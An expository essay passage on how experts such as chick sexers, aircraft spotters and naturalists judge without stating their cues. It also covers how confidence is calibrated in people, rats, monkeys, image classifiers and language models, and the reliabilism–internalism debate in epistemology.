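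Even so, the study does not show that experts use only this contour. A still picture removes touch and movement, so the professionals may have had little but shape to go on, and they may use other cues when they hold a live bird. The sexers said that they looked at the bead, but also that they matched "types". One counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were more than 1,000.

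Biederman and Shiffrar suggested that experts sex most chicks by the simple contour and, for the rare types in which it is hard to see, use other contours particular to that type. Their experiment did not test this. If they are right, a sexer's statement that males are round is true but incomplete, like the loan officer's statement that she goes by income and debts. It describes the ordinary birds but omits the rare types, which the sexer spent most of her training learning. Biederman and Shiffrar also proposed an album of rare types to shorten that training. They believed that Canfield's pictures of the variations were the only ones, apparently unaware that Beeson had learned from photographs in 1934.

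### Horsey's account

Some sexers say that they can't explain particular decisions. Richard Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes one who remembered a colleague's remark about a chick: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Horsey takes such remarks at face value but doesn't find them unusual, since most people can't say how they recognise a chair or a tiger either. He thinks the puzzle is why people learn to recognise tigers without effort, yet kept poultry for thousands of years before anyone learned to sex a day-old chick.

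Horsey's answer is that learners must first attend to the right feature. People automatically attend to the features that distinguish faces and many kinds of animal, but not to a chick's bead, so a teacher has to point it out or they have to find it by long observation. After that, repeated exposure lets an automatic process learn the cue, and the judgement becomes fast and hard to explain. Horsey supports this with a 2001 experiment by Yuhong Jiang and Marvin Chun, in which people unconsciously learned a regularity only if they were attending to the items that carried it. For the logistic judge, a cue that the learner never looks at is effectively absent, so feedback cannot raise its weight. This would explain how a minute of instruction could achieve what Biederman's twenty years of looking had not.

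Horsey also doubts that experts recognise a chick, a plane or a bird as an indivisible whole, even when it feels that way to them. His best evidence comes from reading. Skilled readers feel that they take in whole words at a glance, but when Guy Van Orden asked people whether a word on a screen named a flower, they often accepted "rows", which suggests that they had turned the letters into sounds without noticing. This is an argument by analogy, and reading suits it unusually well because an experimenter can swap the letters of a word one at a time, while a bead has no such obvious parts.

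There is also a legend about aircraft spotting, another of Horsey's cases. In Discover's version, Britain's best wartime spotters could not explain how they told German planes from British ones, so novices learned by guessing while an expert said yes or no. Horsey agrees that the experts could not pass on their skill, but in his account it was the training centres that used trial and error, to design their courses.

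The courses did put cues into words. According to *A Brief History of Aircraft Identification Training* (Vicory, 1968), students in the first British courses, in 1940, memorised the features of each plane's wings, engines, fuselage and tail. James Gibson, who later ran the scribble experiment with Eleanor Gibson, complained that this method favoured features that had names over those that distinguished similar planes. The courses also gave students too little practice. In 1942 the American psychologist Samuel Renshaw instead flashed images of planes on a screen for as little as a hundredth of a second, to force students to take in the whole shape.

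Gibson tested both ideas on American air cadets. Training with briefly flashed pictures helped only when the test pictures were also flashed. Pointing out distinctive features improved recognition slightly, and cadets who had been told only about whole shapes kept asking how to tell similar planes apart.

A later US Army programme combined the two kinds of teaching. Trainees compared similar planes side by side and described the differences aloud, then practised naming planes and saw the right answer each time. They identified 61% of planes in unfamiliar views, against 20% for trainees on the existing course. The new programme took 2.3 times as long per plane, so the extra time may explain some of the difference. These results support Horsey's view that directing attention to features helps people learn, but they do not show what the original spotters had been using.

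Birdwatchers use the word "jizz" for the overall look by which they recognise a bird seen too briefly or from too far away to make out its features. Horsey notes that they usually want to confirm such identifications by other means. He tells of a crowd that gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it came closer, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. The story is consistent with recognition by separate features or by overall shape, because losing a tail changes both.

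*Jizz and the Joy of Pattern Recognition* (Ellis, 2011) describes how British naturalists identify plants. One moss enthusiast could explain step by step how she examined one moss, but she recognised another from six feet away and could not say how. A botanist said he had learned to trust jizz, the overall impression a plant gives, by checking it against definite features. If anyone challenged him, he went back to those features, such as tiny hairs under a leaf. An expert taught beginners to identify one moss by its lopsided leaf, although she could recognise it at once without that feature.

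An expert who is asked for her cue may therefore name a good one that she didn't use. The same could be true of Carlson, who agreed that the bead's contour indicated a chick's sex. An experimenter could test how much sexers rely on the contour by showing them pictures in which only the contour had been altered.

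## How a trained system can be confident without beliefs about its reliability

Some chick sexers hid possible mistakes among the males, which they could do only because some chicks seemed more doubtful to them than others. They had a sense of confidence, a graded signal of how likely a judgement is to be correct. The evidence that produces a judgement can also produce the confidence in it, and feedback can tune that confidence until it matches the actual rate of success. The signal therefore need not rest on a belief such as "I am usually right about chicks like this one".

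### Distance from the criterion

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists adopted in the 1950s, represents the evidence as a single number, x. Random noise makes x vary even when the object is the same. The observer compares x with a fixed value, the criterion, and gives one answer if x is above it and the other if x is below.

Suppose x is a sexer's impression of how round a chick's bead is. It averages +1 for males and −1 for females, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ = 1, and the sexes are equally common. The best criterion is then 0, with chicks above it judged male. About 16% of each sex falls on the wrong side, so the sexer is right about 84% of the time.

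Some of her judgements are much safer than others. To find out how safe a particular one is, divide the frequency with which males produce that x by the frequency with which females do:

e^(−(x − 1)²/2σ²) / e^(−(x + 1)²/2σ²) = e^(2x/σ²)

Because the sexes are equally common, this ratio is also the odds that the chick is male. Its natural logarithm, the log-odds, is 2x/σ². An impression of 1.5 gives log-odds of 3, or odds of about 20 to 1 and a probability of 95%. An impression of 0.2 gives a probability of 60%. Impressions equally far below the criterion give the same probabilities that the chick is female.

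The system computes confidence by multiplying the distance from the criterion by 2/σ² and converting the result to a probability. This is the logistic judge with one cue, whose weight is 2 because σ is 1. The weight determines how steeply confidence rises with the evidence, and it is the only information the system has about its own reliability. A sexer with twice the noise would need a weight of 0.5. Inspecting the system would reveal the number 2, but no tally of past successes and nothing that means "I am usually right".

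### How feedback sets the slope

A sexer with a slope of 1 or 10 would sort every chick as before, because the answer depends only on which side of the criterion x falls. Getting the answers right therefore does not determine the slope. The slope does affect log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the system gave to the correct answer.

Suppose that one answer is right with a true frequency p, and that the system gives it a probability q. The expected loss is

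L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its rate of change as q varies is

dL/dq = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q)

This derivative is zero only when q = p, negative when q is smaller and positive when q is larger, so the expected loss is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. If p is 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected loss of 0.50. Stating 0.95 raises it to 0.64, and stating 0.65 raises it to 0.55, so overconfidence raises the loss more here than an equal amount of underconfidence.

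The logistic judge's update rule reduces log loss step by step. Suppose its slope has reached 3. For chicks with x = 1.5, it gives a 99% probability of being male, although only 95% of them are. The error, y − p, averages −0.04 over many such chicks, so the slope falls. With a slope of 1, it would give 82%, the average error would be positive, and the slope would rise. At a slope of 2, the errors average zero for every value of x, so the slope stops drifting. The system is then calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right, although it has never counted its successes.

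A single slope is enough in this example because the noise is the same for both sexes. If the noise differed, the true log-odds would curve with x, and a system with only one adjustable number would be overconfident for some chicks and underconfident for others. Feedback can calibrate a system only as far as the system can represent the true relation between the evidence and the odds.

People seem to learn this relation from feedback as well. *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* models it with two adjustable numbers, one for how closely confidence follows the evidence and one for a general bias towards high or low confidence. Manipulating the feedback given to participants changed their confidence independently of their performance, as one would expect if feedback can change the slope without changing the criterion.

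### When the noise changes

A slope fixed by training is right only for the training conditions. Suppose the noise doubles, perhaps because the sexer's lamp is failing, and the system gets no information about the change. At x = 1.5 the true log-odds are now 2 × 1.5/4 = 0.75, so the probability that the chick is male is 68%, but the system still gives 95%.

The average case is worse than this single value suggests, because noisier evidence tends to be further from the criterion. After the change, the share of chicks for which x is at least 1.5 away from the criterion rises from 31% to 51%. The system therefore reports at least 95% confidence more often, while its accuracy falls from 84% to 69%.

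*The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* (2016) tested a version of this prediction in people and monkeys who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. On some trials, the experimenters made the strength of the motion fluctuate from moment to moment around its usual average. The fluctuations made the observers faster and more confident, even where their accuracy barely changed. The observers apparently converted the fluctuating evidence into confidence with a slope suited to steadier motion.

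### Reliability sensed on each trial

Many kinds of noise leave traces in the input, such as dimness in a picture. A system that can detect these traces can adjust its slope immediately, without waiting for feedback. Ernst and Banks (2002) showed that people do something similar when they combine sight and touch.

Four people judged the height of a raised ridge, about 55 mm tall, that they could see and also feel between finger and thumb. The ridge was virtual, so the experimenters could make the seen height differ slightly from the felt one and find out how much each sense contributed to the judgement. In theory, the estimate with the least noise is a weighted average in which each sense counts in proportion to the inverse of its variance:

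w(vision) = (1/σ²(vision)) / (1/σ²(vision) + 1/σ²(touch))

The experimenters first measured how well people judged height with each sense alone. People could just detect a difference of about 8.5% by touch, 4% by sight when the picture was clear, and 20% by sight when it was noisiest. Putting these thresholds into the formula gives vision a weight of about 0.82 for the clear picture and 0.15 for the noisiest. People's actual judgements were close to the predictions. The noise level changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so people must have set the weights during the one second that each ridge appeared.

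The participants got no feedback, and none of them noticed that sight and touch had ever disagreed. The experimenters also described how the brain could weight sight and touch correctly without calculating any variance. Suppose each neuron in a group responds most to a particular height. A clear picture makes a few neurons respond strongly, while a noisy one spreads the activity over many. If the brain multiplies the pattern from vision by the pattern from touch, the result peaks closer to the peak of the sharper pattern.

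Artificial networks can learn to estimate noise too. *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* describes networks that estimate a sound's location or pitch and the uncertainty of each estimate. When people bet on their own judgements of the same kind, their bets closely followed the networks' uncertainty.

A system can sense reliability in this way only if it has already learned which features of the input go with large errors. Even then, it can't detect a problem when the input contains no sign of it. If a hatchery switched to a breed whose females had rounder beads, every bead would still look sharp, and the sexer would make mistakes with confidence.

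### A belief about one's record

The sexer could also believe that she is right about 98% of chicks. This is a different kind of information, because she can learn it from the hatchery's records without handling another bird. If the manager tells her about the new breed, she can conclude before the first box arrives that she will make more mistakes, and ask for a slower shift. She can compare her record with a colleague's, or work out whether she would earn anything after a hatchery's charges for errors.

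A slope of 2 allows none of this. The system cannot use the slope to answer a question about its past, and telling the system that it did badly yesterday leaves the slope unchanged. Only more trials with feedback will change it. A system that senses noise can react to a dim lamp, but it cannot use a letter from the hatchery either.

Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, believe that the ability to report explicitly on the reliability of one's own internal operations sets humans apart from other animals. But a person's belief about their own reliability may not determine how confident that person feels. A chick sexer may know from her records that she often misjudges one rare type and still feel sure each time she sees it.

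### Confidence in rats and monkeys

Animals cannot say how sure they are, so experimenters infer it from their behaviour. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, trained ten rats to sniff a mixture of two odours and go left or right depending on which was stronger. If the rat was right, a drop of water arrived after a random delay of between half a second and eight seconds. If it was wrong, no water came, and the rat eventually gave up and started another trial. How long it was willing to wait therefore indicated how confident it was in its choice. The experimenters also withheld the water after 10–15% of correct choices, so that they could measure how long the rats would wait after those too.

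They also worked out how long a rat should wait. At each moment it should compare the chance that water is about to arrive with what it could earn by leaving. If C is the probability that its choice was right, the best waiting time is

t = τ ln[C/(1 − C) × (1 − κτ)/κτ]

where τ, 1.5 seconds here, describes how the delays were distributed and κ is the rate at which the rat could earn rewards by starting again. The term ln[C/(1 − C)] is the log-odds, so the best waiting time rises in a straight line with the log-odds. A rat whose confidence went up from 80% to 95% should wait 2.3 seconds longer, whatever the value of κ.

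The rats were more often right on trials where they waited longer. This alone would not show that they had a signal of confidence, because they could have learned that nearly pure odours are rewarded more often than even mixtures. But a rat following that rule would wait a long time after any nearly pure odour, even when it had gone the wrong way. In fact, the purer the odour, the longer the rats waited after correct choices and the less time they waited after mistakes.

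The reversal follows if confidence is the distance between the evidence and a criterion. A mistake occurs when noise carries the evidence across the criterion. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the stimulus is hard and the evidence averages 0.25 above the criterion, mistaken evidence lands an average of 0.71 on the wrong side. If the stimulus is easy and the evidence averages 2 above, noise seldom carries it across, and mistaken evidence lands an average of only 0.37 on the wrong side, so mistakes about easy stimuli are made with the least confidence.

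In 2008 Adam Kepecs and colleagues reported neurons in rats' orbitofrontal cortex whose firing matched such a model of confidence. This region, at the front of the brain, helps animals evaluate expected outcomes. When Lak and colleagues temporarily inactivated it, how long the rats waited no longer followed their confidence properly, but they chose between left and right as accurately as before.

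Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision*, gave monkeys a different bet. A monkey watched moving dots for between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds, then looked at one of two targets to report which of two directions the dots were mostly drifting. It got juice if it was right. On a random half of trials, a third target appeared after the dots had gone, and looking at it earned a smaller but certain amount of juice.

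The monkeys took the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned it down, they were more accurate than on equally difficult trials where it was not offered. This held even when the experimenters replayed exactly the same dots, so the monkeys cannot have been judging the difficulty of the display alone. They must have used something that varied inside them.

Kiani and Shadlen recorded from 70 neurons in a part of the parietal cortex where activity builds up as evidence for one direction accumulates. High firing rates preceded a choice of the target that a neuron represented, and low rates preceded a choice of the opposite target. The monkey was more likely to take the sure reward when the rates were intermediate before the third target appeared. Chance fluctuations in a single neuron's firing slightly changed the odds of that choice.

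In one model of how monkeys judge motion, confidence depends on how much evidence has accumulated and how long that took. The same amount of evidence gives less confidence if it took longer to accumulate, because strong motion would have produced it sooner. To calculate the log-odds that a choice is correct from the evidence and the time, the model averages over all the motion strengths the monkey might be seeing. A monkey could have learned the range of strengths only from experience of the task.

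### The first-order objection

Both experiments are limited as evidence for self-knowledge because the same quantity, which psychologists call first-order evidence, determines both the choice and the bet. A rat needs only the distance between its impression of an odour and the boundary, and a monkey needs only how far one accumulator is ahead of the other. Neither needs information about its own ability to judge. *Metacognition in human decision-making*, a 2012 review, uses the cautious word "claim" for the reported discovery of neurons that encode subjective confidence.

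An artificial network described in *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* (2020) illustrates the objection. It learned the monkeys' task and, like them, took the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief, although it was built without a separate part for monitoring its own decisions.

Lak and colleagues' inactivation result is the best reply, because switching off one region disrupted the rats' waiting times but not their choices. If a single process produced both, the inactivation should have harmed both or neither. But the region might only convert the distance from the boundary into a waiting time, as a second stage of processing that still has no information about how often the rat is right. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance* (2022) adapts the waiting task for monkeys and describes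 the prefrontal cortex's part in it as evidence of "metacognitive introspection". That term fits if introspection means one brain signal tracking another, but a stricter definition requires a self-report, and a wait is at most a very simple one.

Later work has strengthened the link between evidence and confidence. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018) used light to silence small groups of neurons that respond to motion. This biased both the monkeys' judgements of direction and their confidence. The effect faded, perhaps because the monkeys learned to rely on other neurons. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found that shortly before a monkey reports its choice, parietal neurons carry information about whether that choice is correct. This surprised them because a process that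 stops at a fixed threshold might be expected to end at the same level for right and wrong choices.

Confidence need not be a true probability either. *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence* (Locke, Landy and Mamassian, 2022) distinguishes observers who compute the probability of being correct from observers who go by the strength of the evidence or by rough cues such as how blurred a picture is. All of them could bet sensibly in familiar conditions, but their bets will differ when conditions change. An animal that only measures distance from the boundary will then be as overconfident as the sexer with the failing lamp.

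An experimenter could look for a belief about reliability by letting an animal learn that it is bad at one task, then checking whether it bets less on a related task before it gets any feedback on that second task. A person can pass such a test after being told in one sentence that they are bad at the first task. An animal that passed would have used information about its past performance as well as the current evidence.

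### Overconfident image classifiers

In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues reported that the image classifiers of the time were not calibrated, although engineers train most neural networks to minimise log loss, which should encourage calibration. Deeper networks were more accurate than the small ones of the 1990s but assigned much higher probabilities to their answers than their accuracy justified.

Log loss is lowest when a network's probabilities match how often it is right, but training reduces the loss only on the training examples. Once a large network classifies nearly all of these correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by pushing its probabilities towards 100%. It still misclassifies some new pictures, but with the high confidence it learned from the training examples.

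Guo and colleagues found that a very simple repair worked well. The network divides all its scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. Engineers choose the temperature that minimises log loss on examples kept out of training. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so accuracy does not change. For the sexer whose noise had doubled, the right temperature would be 4, which reduces her slope from 2 to 0.5. Someone still has to notice the problem and supply labelled examples from the new conditions.

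### Calibration over meanings

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, with log loss as the penalty for each prediction. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed that large models could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. If a model gave the letter B a probability of 70%, B was right about 70% of the time. They also had models propose an answer and then assess whether it was true, using the probability of the token "true" to measure their confidence.

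Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because a model can express one answer in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, it may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of its confidence in Paris. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked each question 50 times and grouped the responses by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. The model is calibrated over meanings if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

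Nobody trains base models to be calibrated over the meanings of their answers, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that next-token prediction can produce this calibration anyway. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, it could lower its loss by making every wording of its most probable answer a little less likely on those questions. If there were only two possible answers, the expected loss on those questions would fall from 0.70 to 0.67. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

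The rest of the argument is less certain. It assumes that training finds any such improvement that is easy for the model to learn. To make this one, the model has to adjust its first token according to how likely it is to end up with a Paris-type answer, so it must carry information about which answers it is likely to give before it starts writing. It need not carry information about which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues tested for information about likely answers by training a small set of extra weights to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The more easily a model learned to do this, the better calibrated it tended to be.

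They ran more than 650 experiments on questions about general knowledge and mathematics, using models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and small models were calibrated about as well as large ones. A weak model's confidence can therefore accurately reflect how often it is wrong, just as the logistic judge can be calibrated even when its evidence is poor.

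Base models were no longer well calibrated in mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. A model often cannot predict the result of a calculation before doing it, so the mechanism no longer applies. The models were underconfident. The most common final answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right, but it appeared in only a modest share of the 50 attempts.

### What reward training does

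Developers turn base models into assistants and problem-solvers with further training, much of which rewards good answers instead of penalising bad predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one family. The base model and a second version, trained further on example conversations but still with log loss, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, made by training the second to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, was much worse calibrated. Other models given this kind of later training were also mostly overconfident.

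Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no reason to keep its uncertainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer and an admission of ignorance as little as a mistake. They had a model state a numerical confidence q after each answer, and changed the reward to

R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, another proper scoring rule. For an answer with probability p of being right, the best q is p, and the expected reward is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chances.

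Log loss would not work in place of the Brier score, because it has no upper limit. A model that gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right and reported 50% confidence would earn −0.19 on average. It could earn 0 by giving an absurd answer and reporting 0% confidence. With the Brier score, the first answer earns 0.25 on average and the absurd one still earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model could not always find the answer. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

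| Training | Correct on trained task | Calibration error on trained task | Correct on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model in the middle row was wrong on 37% and 46% of the questions, so its calibration errors of 0.37 and 0.46 are what it would score if it gave 100% confidence every time. Its stated confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Adding the Brier score almost eliminated the calibration error on the trained task and reduced accuracy only slightly.

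A low calibration error can be misleading. A model that gave every answer 62% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated on the trained task, but its confidence scores would not help anyone decide which answers to check. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one. With the new reward, it did so 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. On unfamiliar tests, its calibration error remained considerable, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

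Most of the improvement came from the feedback, though some might have come from the model's reasoning aloud about its uncertainty, which the new training encouraged. Asking the conventionally trained model to reason this way reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the newly trained model had an error of 0.09 even without such reasoning.

### Confidence inside and confidence in words

Damani and colleagues trained a model to write its confidence as a number, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues inferred confidence from how often a model gave each answer. These two measures can differ, much as people with blindsight can guess well about objects they deny seeing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated verbal confidence, or the reverse. A model computes token probabilities whenever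 it produces text, but a statement such as "I am 80% sure" is part of the text itself. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn to write such statements from how people express confidence and not from how often they are right.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models' stated confidence had calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27, while confidence taken from their token probabilities had errors of 0.03 to 0.11 after temperature scaling. This comparison favours the token probabilities, because the experimenters had corrected only those. When they also corrected the stated confidence, by replacing each level with the accuracy that usually went with it, its error fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. The models had used the wrong scale, but their statements did contain information about which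 answers were right. The corrected statements also helped to predict when a model would decline to answer.

Such a correction works only if stated confidence varies. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-following models with 3 to 9 billion weights state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Rescaling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that were given the same percentage.

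*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found that, in translation, models' stated confidence in individual words picked out errors about as well as internal measures of confidence did, or better, depending on the model. The two kinds of confidence showed no significant correlation, so each may have caught errors that the other missed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) helps explain why earlier comparisons gave conflicting results about which measure is better. Even for the same answers, the result can depend on how the experimenters compare the two.

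The gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy may begin inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states contain well-calibrated information about accuracy along one direction, while stated confidence follows another, almost at right angles to it. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be nearly at right angles, so the finding shows that the directions are not aligned, but not that anything keeps them apart. Using the accuracy signal to steer stated confidence improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

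Fine-tuning can improve several measures of confidence at once. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that trains models to state calibrated confidence. The method also improved confidence estimates that combined several attempts at the same question. Their calibration error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on questions like those in training, and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other questions. As with Damani and colleagues' model, calibration was worse outside the training conditions.

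A model can therefore learn to write "80%" when that is the right confidence, just as the logistic judge learns its slope, from errors it does not remember. Unlike the logistic judge, it can also read, so an experimenter could tell it that nine of its last ten answers in some field were wrong, and see whether its stated confidence fell, whether its internal probabilities moved too, and whether either change was limited to that field.

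## Whether a reliable judge needs reasons to trust its own judgement

A chick sexer can sort birds accurately, and with appropriate confidence in each judgement, without having any beliefs about her own track record. Philosophers disagree about whether she knows that a chick is male or is merely very good at getting it right. Reliabilists think a sufficiently reliable method can justify her belief even if she doesn't know the method is reliable. Internalists think she also needs some grasp of why her belief is likely to be true.

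### Reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman supposed only that something must make a belief justified, and that this might be a process the believer knows nothing about. Many philosophers had assumed that anyone with a justified belief could state the justification if asked, but Goldman did not. In his view, whether a belief is justified depends on how it came about. One of his characters, Nelson, believes a complicated mathematical truth, which could not possibly be false, but his belief is unjustified because he reached it by confused reasoning.

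The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes Goldman's theory, process reliabilism. Its main principle is that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable cognitive process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. Sight and memory are usually reliable, while guesswork and wishful thinking are not. Goldman left the required proportion vague, though it must be well above half. For a belief inferred from other beliefs to be justified, those beliefs must also be justified, and the method of inference must usually lead from truths to truths. In the simplest version of reliabilism about knowledge, a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and a reliable process produced the belief.

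### The internalist demand

Laurence BonJour, the best-known critic of this view, defined internalism as the requirement that everything that justifies a belief be accessible to the believer. His reason, quoted in Hauptli's *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (2013), is that people have a duty to reflect critically on their beliefs, and that doing so rules out believing things they know of no reliable way to find out.

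Internalists face the difficulty that their demand for reasons may never end. If a person must support each belief with another, she must support the second with a third, and so on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* explains that Goldman stops the regress at beliefs produced by a reliable process, such as sight, that does not start from other beliefs. BonJour objected that this merely excuses some beliefs from a requirement that applies to all the others.

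Philosophers use the example of a chick sexer to suggest that the internalist demand is excessive. They imagine a sexer who is reliable but doesn't know how she does it, or is mistaken about how. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Robert Brandom repeated a story that sexers believe they go by sight but really go by smell. However, the professionals in Biederman and Shiffrar's experiment did well above chance with photographs, where they could not have relied on smell. It seems natural to say that the imagined sexer knows which chicks are male, although she can't give reasons.

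But the example combines two kinds of ignorance. A sexer may not know which cue she uses, and she may not know that she is usually right. Real sexers lacked at most the first kind of knowledge, because hatcheries recorded their mistakes and paid them accordingly. A sexer who has seen her record can reason that she judged this chick male, that her judgements are nearly always right, and that the chick is therefore probably male. She can state this reason even if she cannot name the cue. Testing whether reliability alone is enough therefore requires a case in which the sexer does not know her record either.

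### Norman and Truetemp

BonJour did this in 1980 with an invented clairvoyant called Norman. Norman's power is completely reliable, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his own possession of it. One day it gives him the belief that the president is in New York. He has no image of the president or of the city, only the belief, and it is true. BonJour's argument runs as follows:

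1. If reliabilism is true, a belief that comes from a reliable process is justified, whatever the believer thinks about that process.
2. Norman's belief comes from a reliable process.
3. Either Norman believes that he is clairvoyant or he does not.
4. If he does, he has no reason to think so, and it is irrational to rest a belief about the president on it.
5. If he does not, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and it is irrational to go on believing that he is in New York.
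6. An irrational belief is not justified.

It follows that Norman's belief is unjustified and that reliabilism is false. BonJour used a bet to support the charge that Norman is irrational. Suppose Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the attorney general is in Chicago, and he has to bet money on one of the two beliefs. BonJour thought the rational choice would be the belief about the attorney general, even though Norman's clairvoyance is never wrong.

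Robert Fogelin replied that the duty to reflect would rule out too much. People can tell without looking whether their legs are slightly apart, thanks to receptors in their muscles and joints. Most have never heard of this sense, and those who believe there are only five senses are committed to denying that it exists. Nobody thinks them irrational for believing their legs are apart. But people have relied on this sense all their lives and would have noticed if it often misled them, whereas Norman has never checked a hunch.

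In 1990 Keith Lehrer gave an example without the paranormal, which Nagel (2012) quotes in *Knowledge and Reliability*. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him think of the right figure. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks a thermometer. When he thinks that it is 104 degrees, he is right, but Lehrer took it as obvious that he does not know this.

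Goldman shared the intuition that Norman and Truetemp lack knowledge, but he doubted that it counted against reliabilism. He suggested that people judge a belief by comparing the method behind it with a mental list of good and bad methods, sorted by how reliable each has seemed to them. Clairvoyance resembles methods they have listed as bad, so they reject Norman's belief even when told that his power works. This explanation fits Norman better than Truetemp, whose implant is not on anyone's list. Nagel points out that we might expect an unfamiliar method to leave people with no intuition either way, but many feel strongly that Truetemp does not know.

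In his 1979 paper, Goldman imagined a surgeon who puts a patient into a brain state that makes the patient believe he is in that state. Goldman stipulated that nobody could have this belief without being in the state, so it could not be false, but he still called it unjustified. He meant to show that a belief needs the right kind of cause as well as a guarantee of truth. The example is awkward for Goldman because Lehrer in effect asked why a reliable cause should be enough if the believer is equally unaware of it.

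### Where the ability came from

Some reliabilists accept the verdict on Norman and Truetemp and add a condition that neither man meets. Jack Lyons requires beliefs not based on inference to come from what he calls a primal system. Such a system produces beliefs without any reasoning the person can observe, and it develops through a combination of learning and inborn constraints. Truetemp's device is neither inborn nor learned. Lyons thinks BonJour's story suggests a similar origin for Norman's power, such as a recent encounter with radioactive waste.

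To support this, Lyons described Nyrmoon, whose alien species evolved clairvoyance as an ordinary sense. Nyrmoon has never thought about its reliability, but his belief about his president's whereabouts seems justified. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) responds with the case of Nyrmoon's cousin, Noramoon, who was born without the sense but acquired an even better version from radioactive waste an hour after birth. Her beliefs fail Lyons's condition, yet Beddor is inclined to think they are as justified as Nyrmoon's.

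John Greco requires that the process belong to the person's cognitive character, which means it must be stable and fit with her other abilities. A single strange hunch does not meet this requirement, but Norman could have hunches every day that all agree with what he sees and hears. Greco therefore also asks whether the ability responds to evidence against it. A chick sexer's ability might well qualify, since she could stop trusting her impressions if she heard that the hatchery had changed breeds.

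Nagel argues that Truetemp is not reliable. The device only puts a thought into his head, and he accepts it without reflection. Someone who accepts puzzling thoughts like this would often be wrong, so the whole process is unreliable even if it has produced only true beliefs so far. Lehrer could reply that the device makes Truetemp accept only correct thoughts, or that it gives him the belief directly. Nagel thinks intuitions are a poor guide to such a version, because people find it hard to imagine someone forming beliefs without thinking about them.

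### Evidence against one's own reliability

Another reply keeps the original principle but adds that evidence can defeat a belief by removing justification it would otherwise have had. In Beddor's example, Dina sees a red sculpture in a gallery and believes that it is red. A member of staff then tells her that it is white and lit by hidden red lights. Even if he is mistaken and her eyes are working perfectly, she is no longer justified in believing that the sculpture is red. She did not need a belief about her eyesight to be justified at first, but she cannot ignore evidence that it is misleading her.

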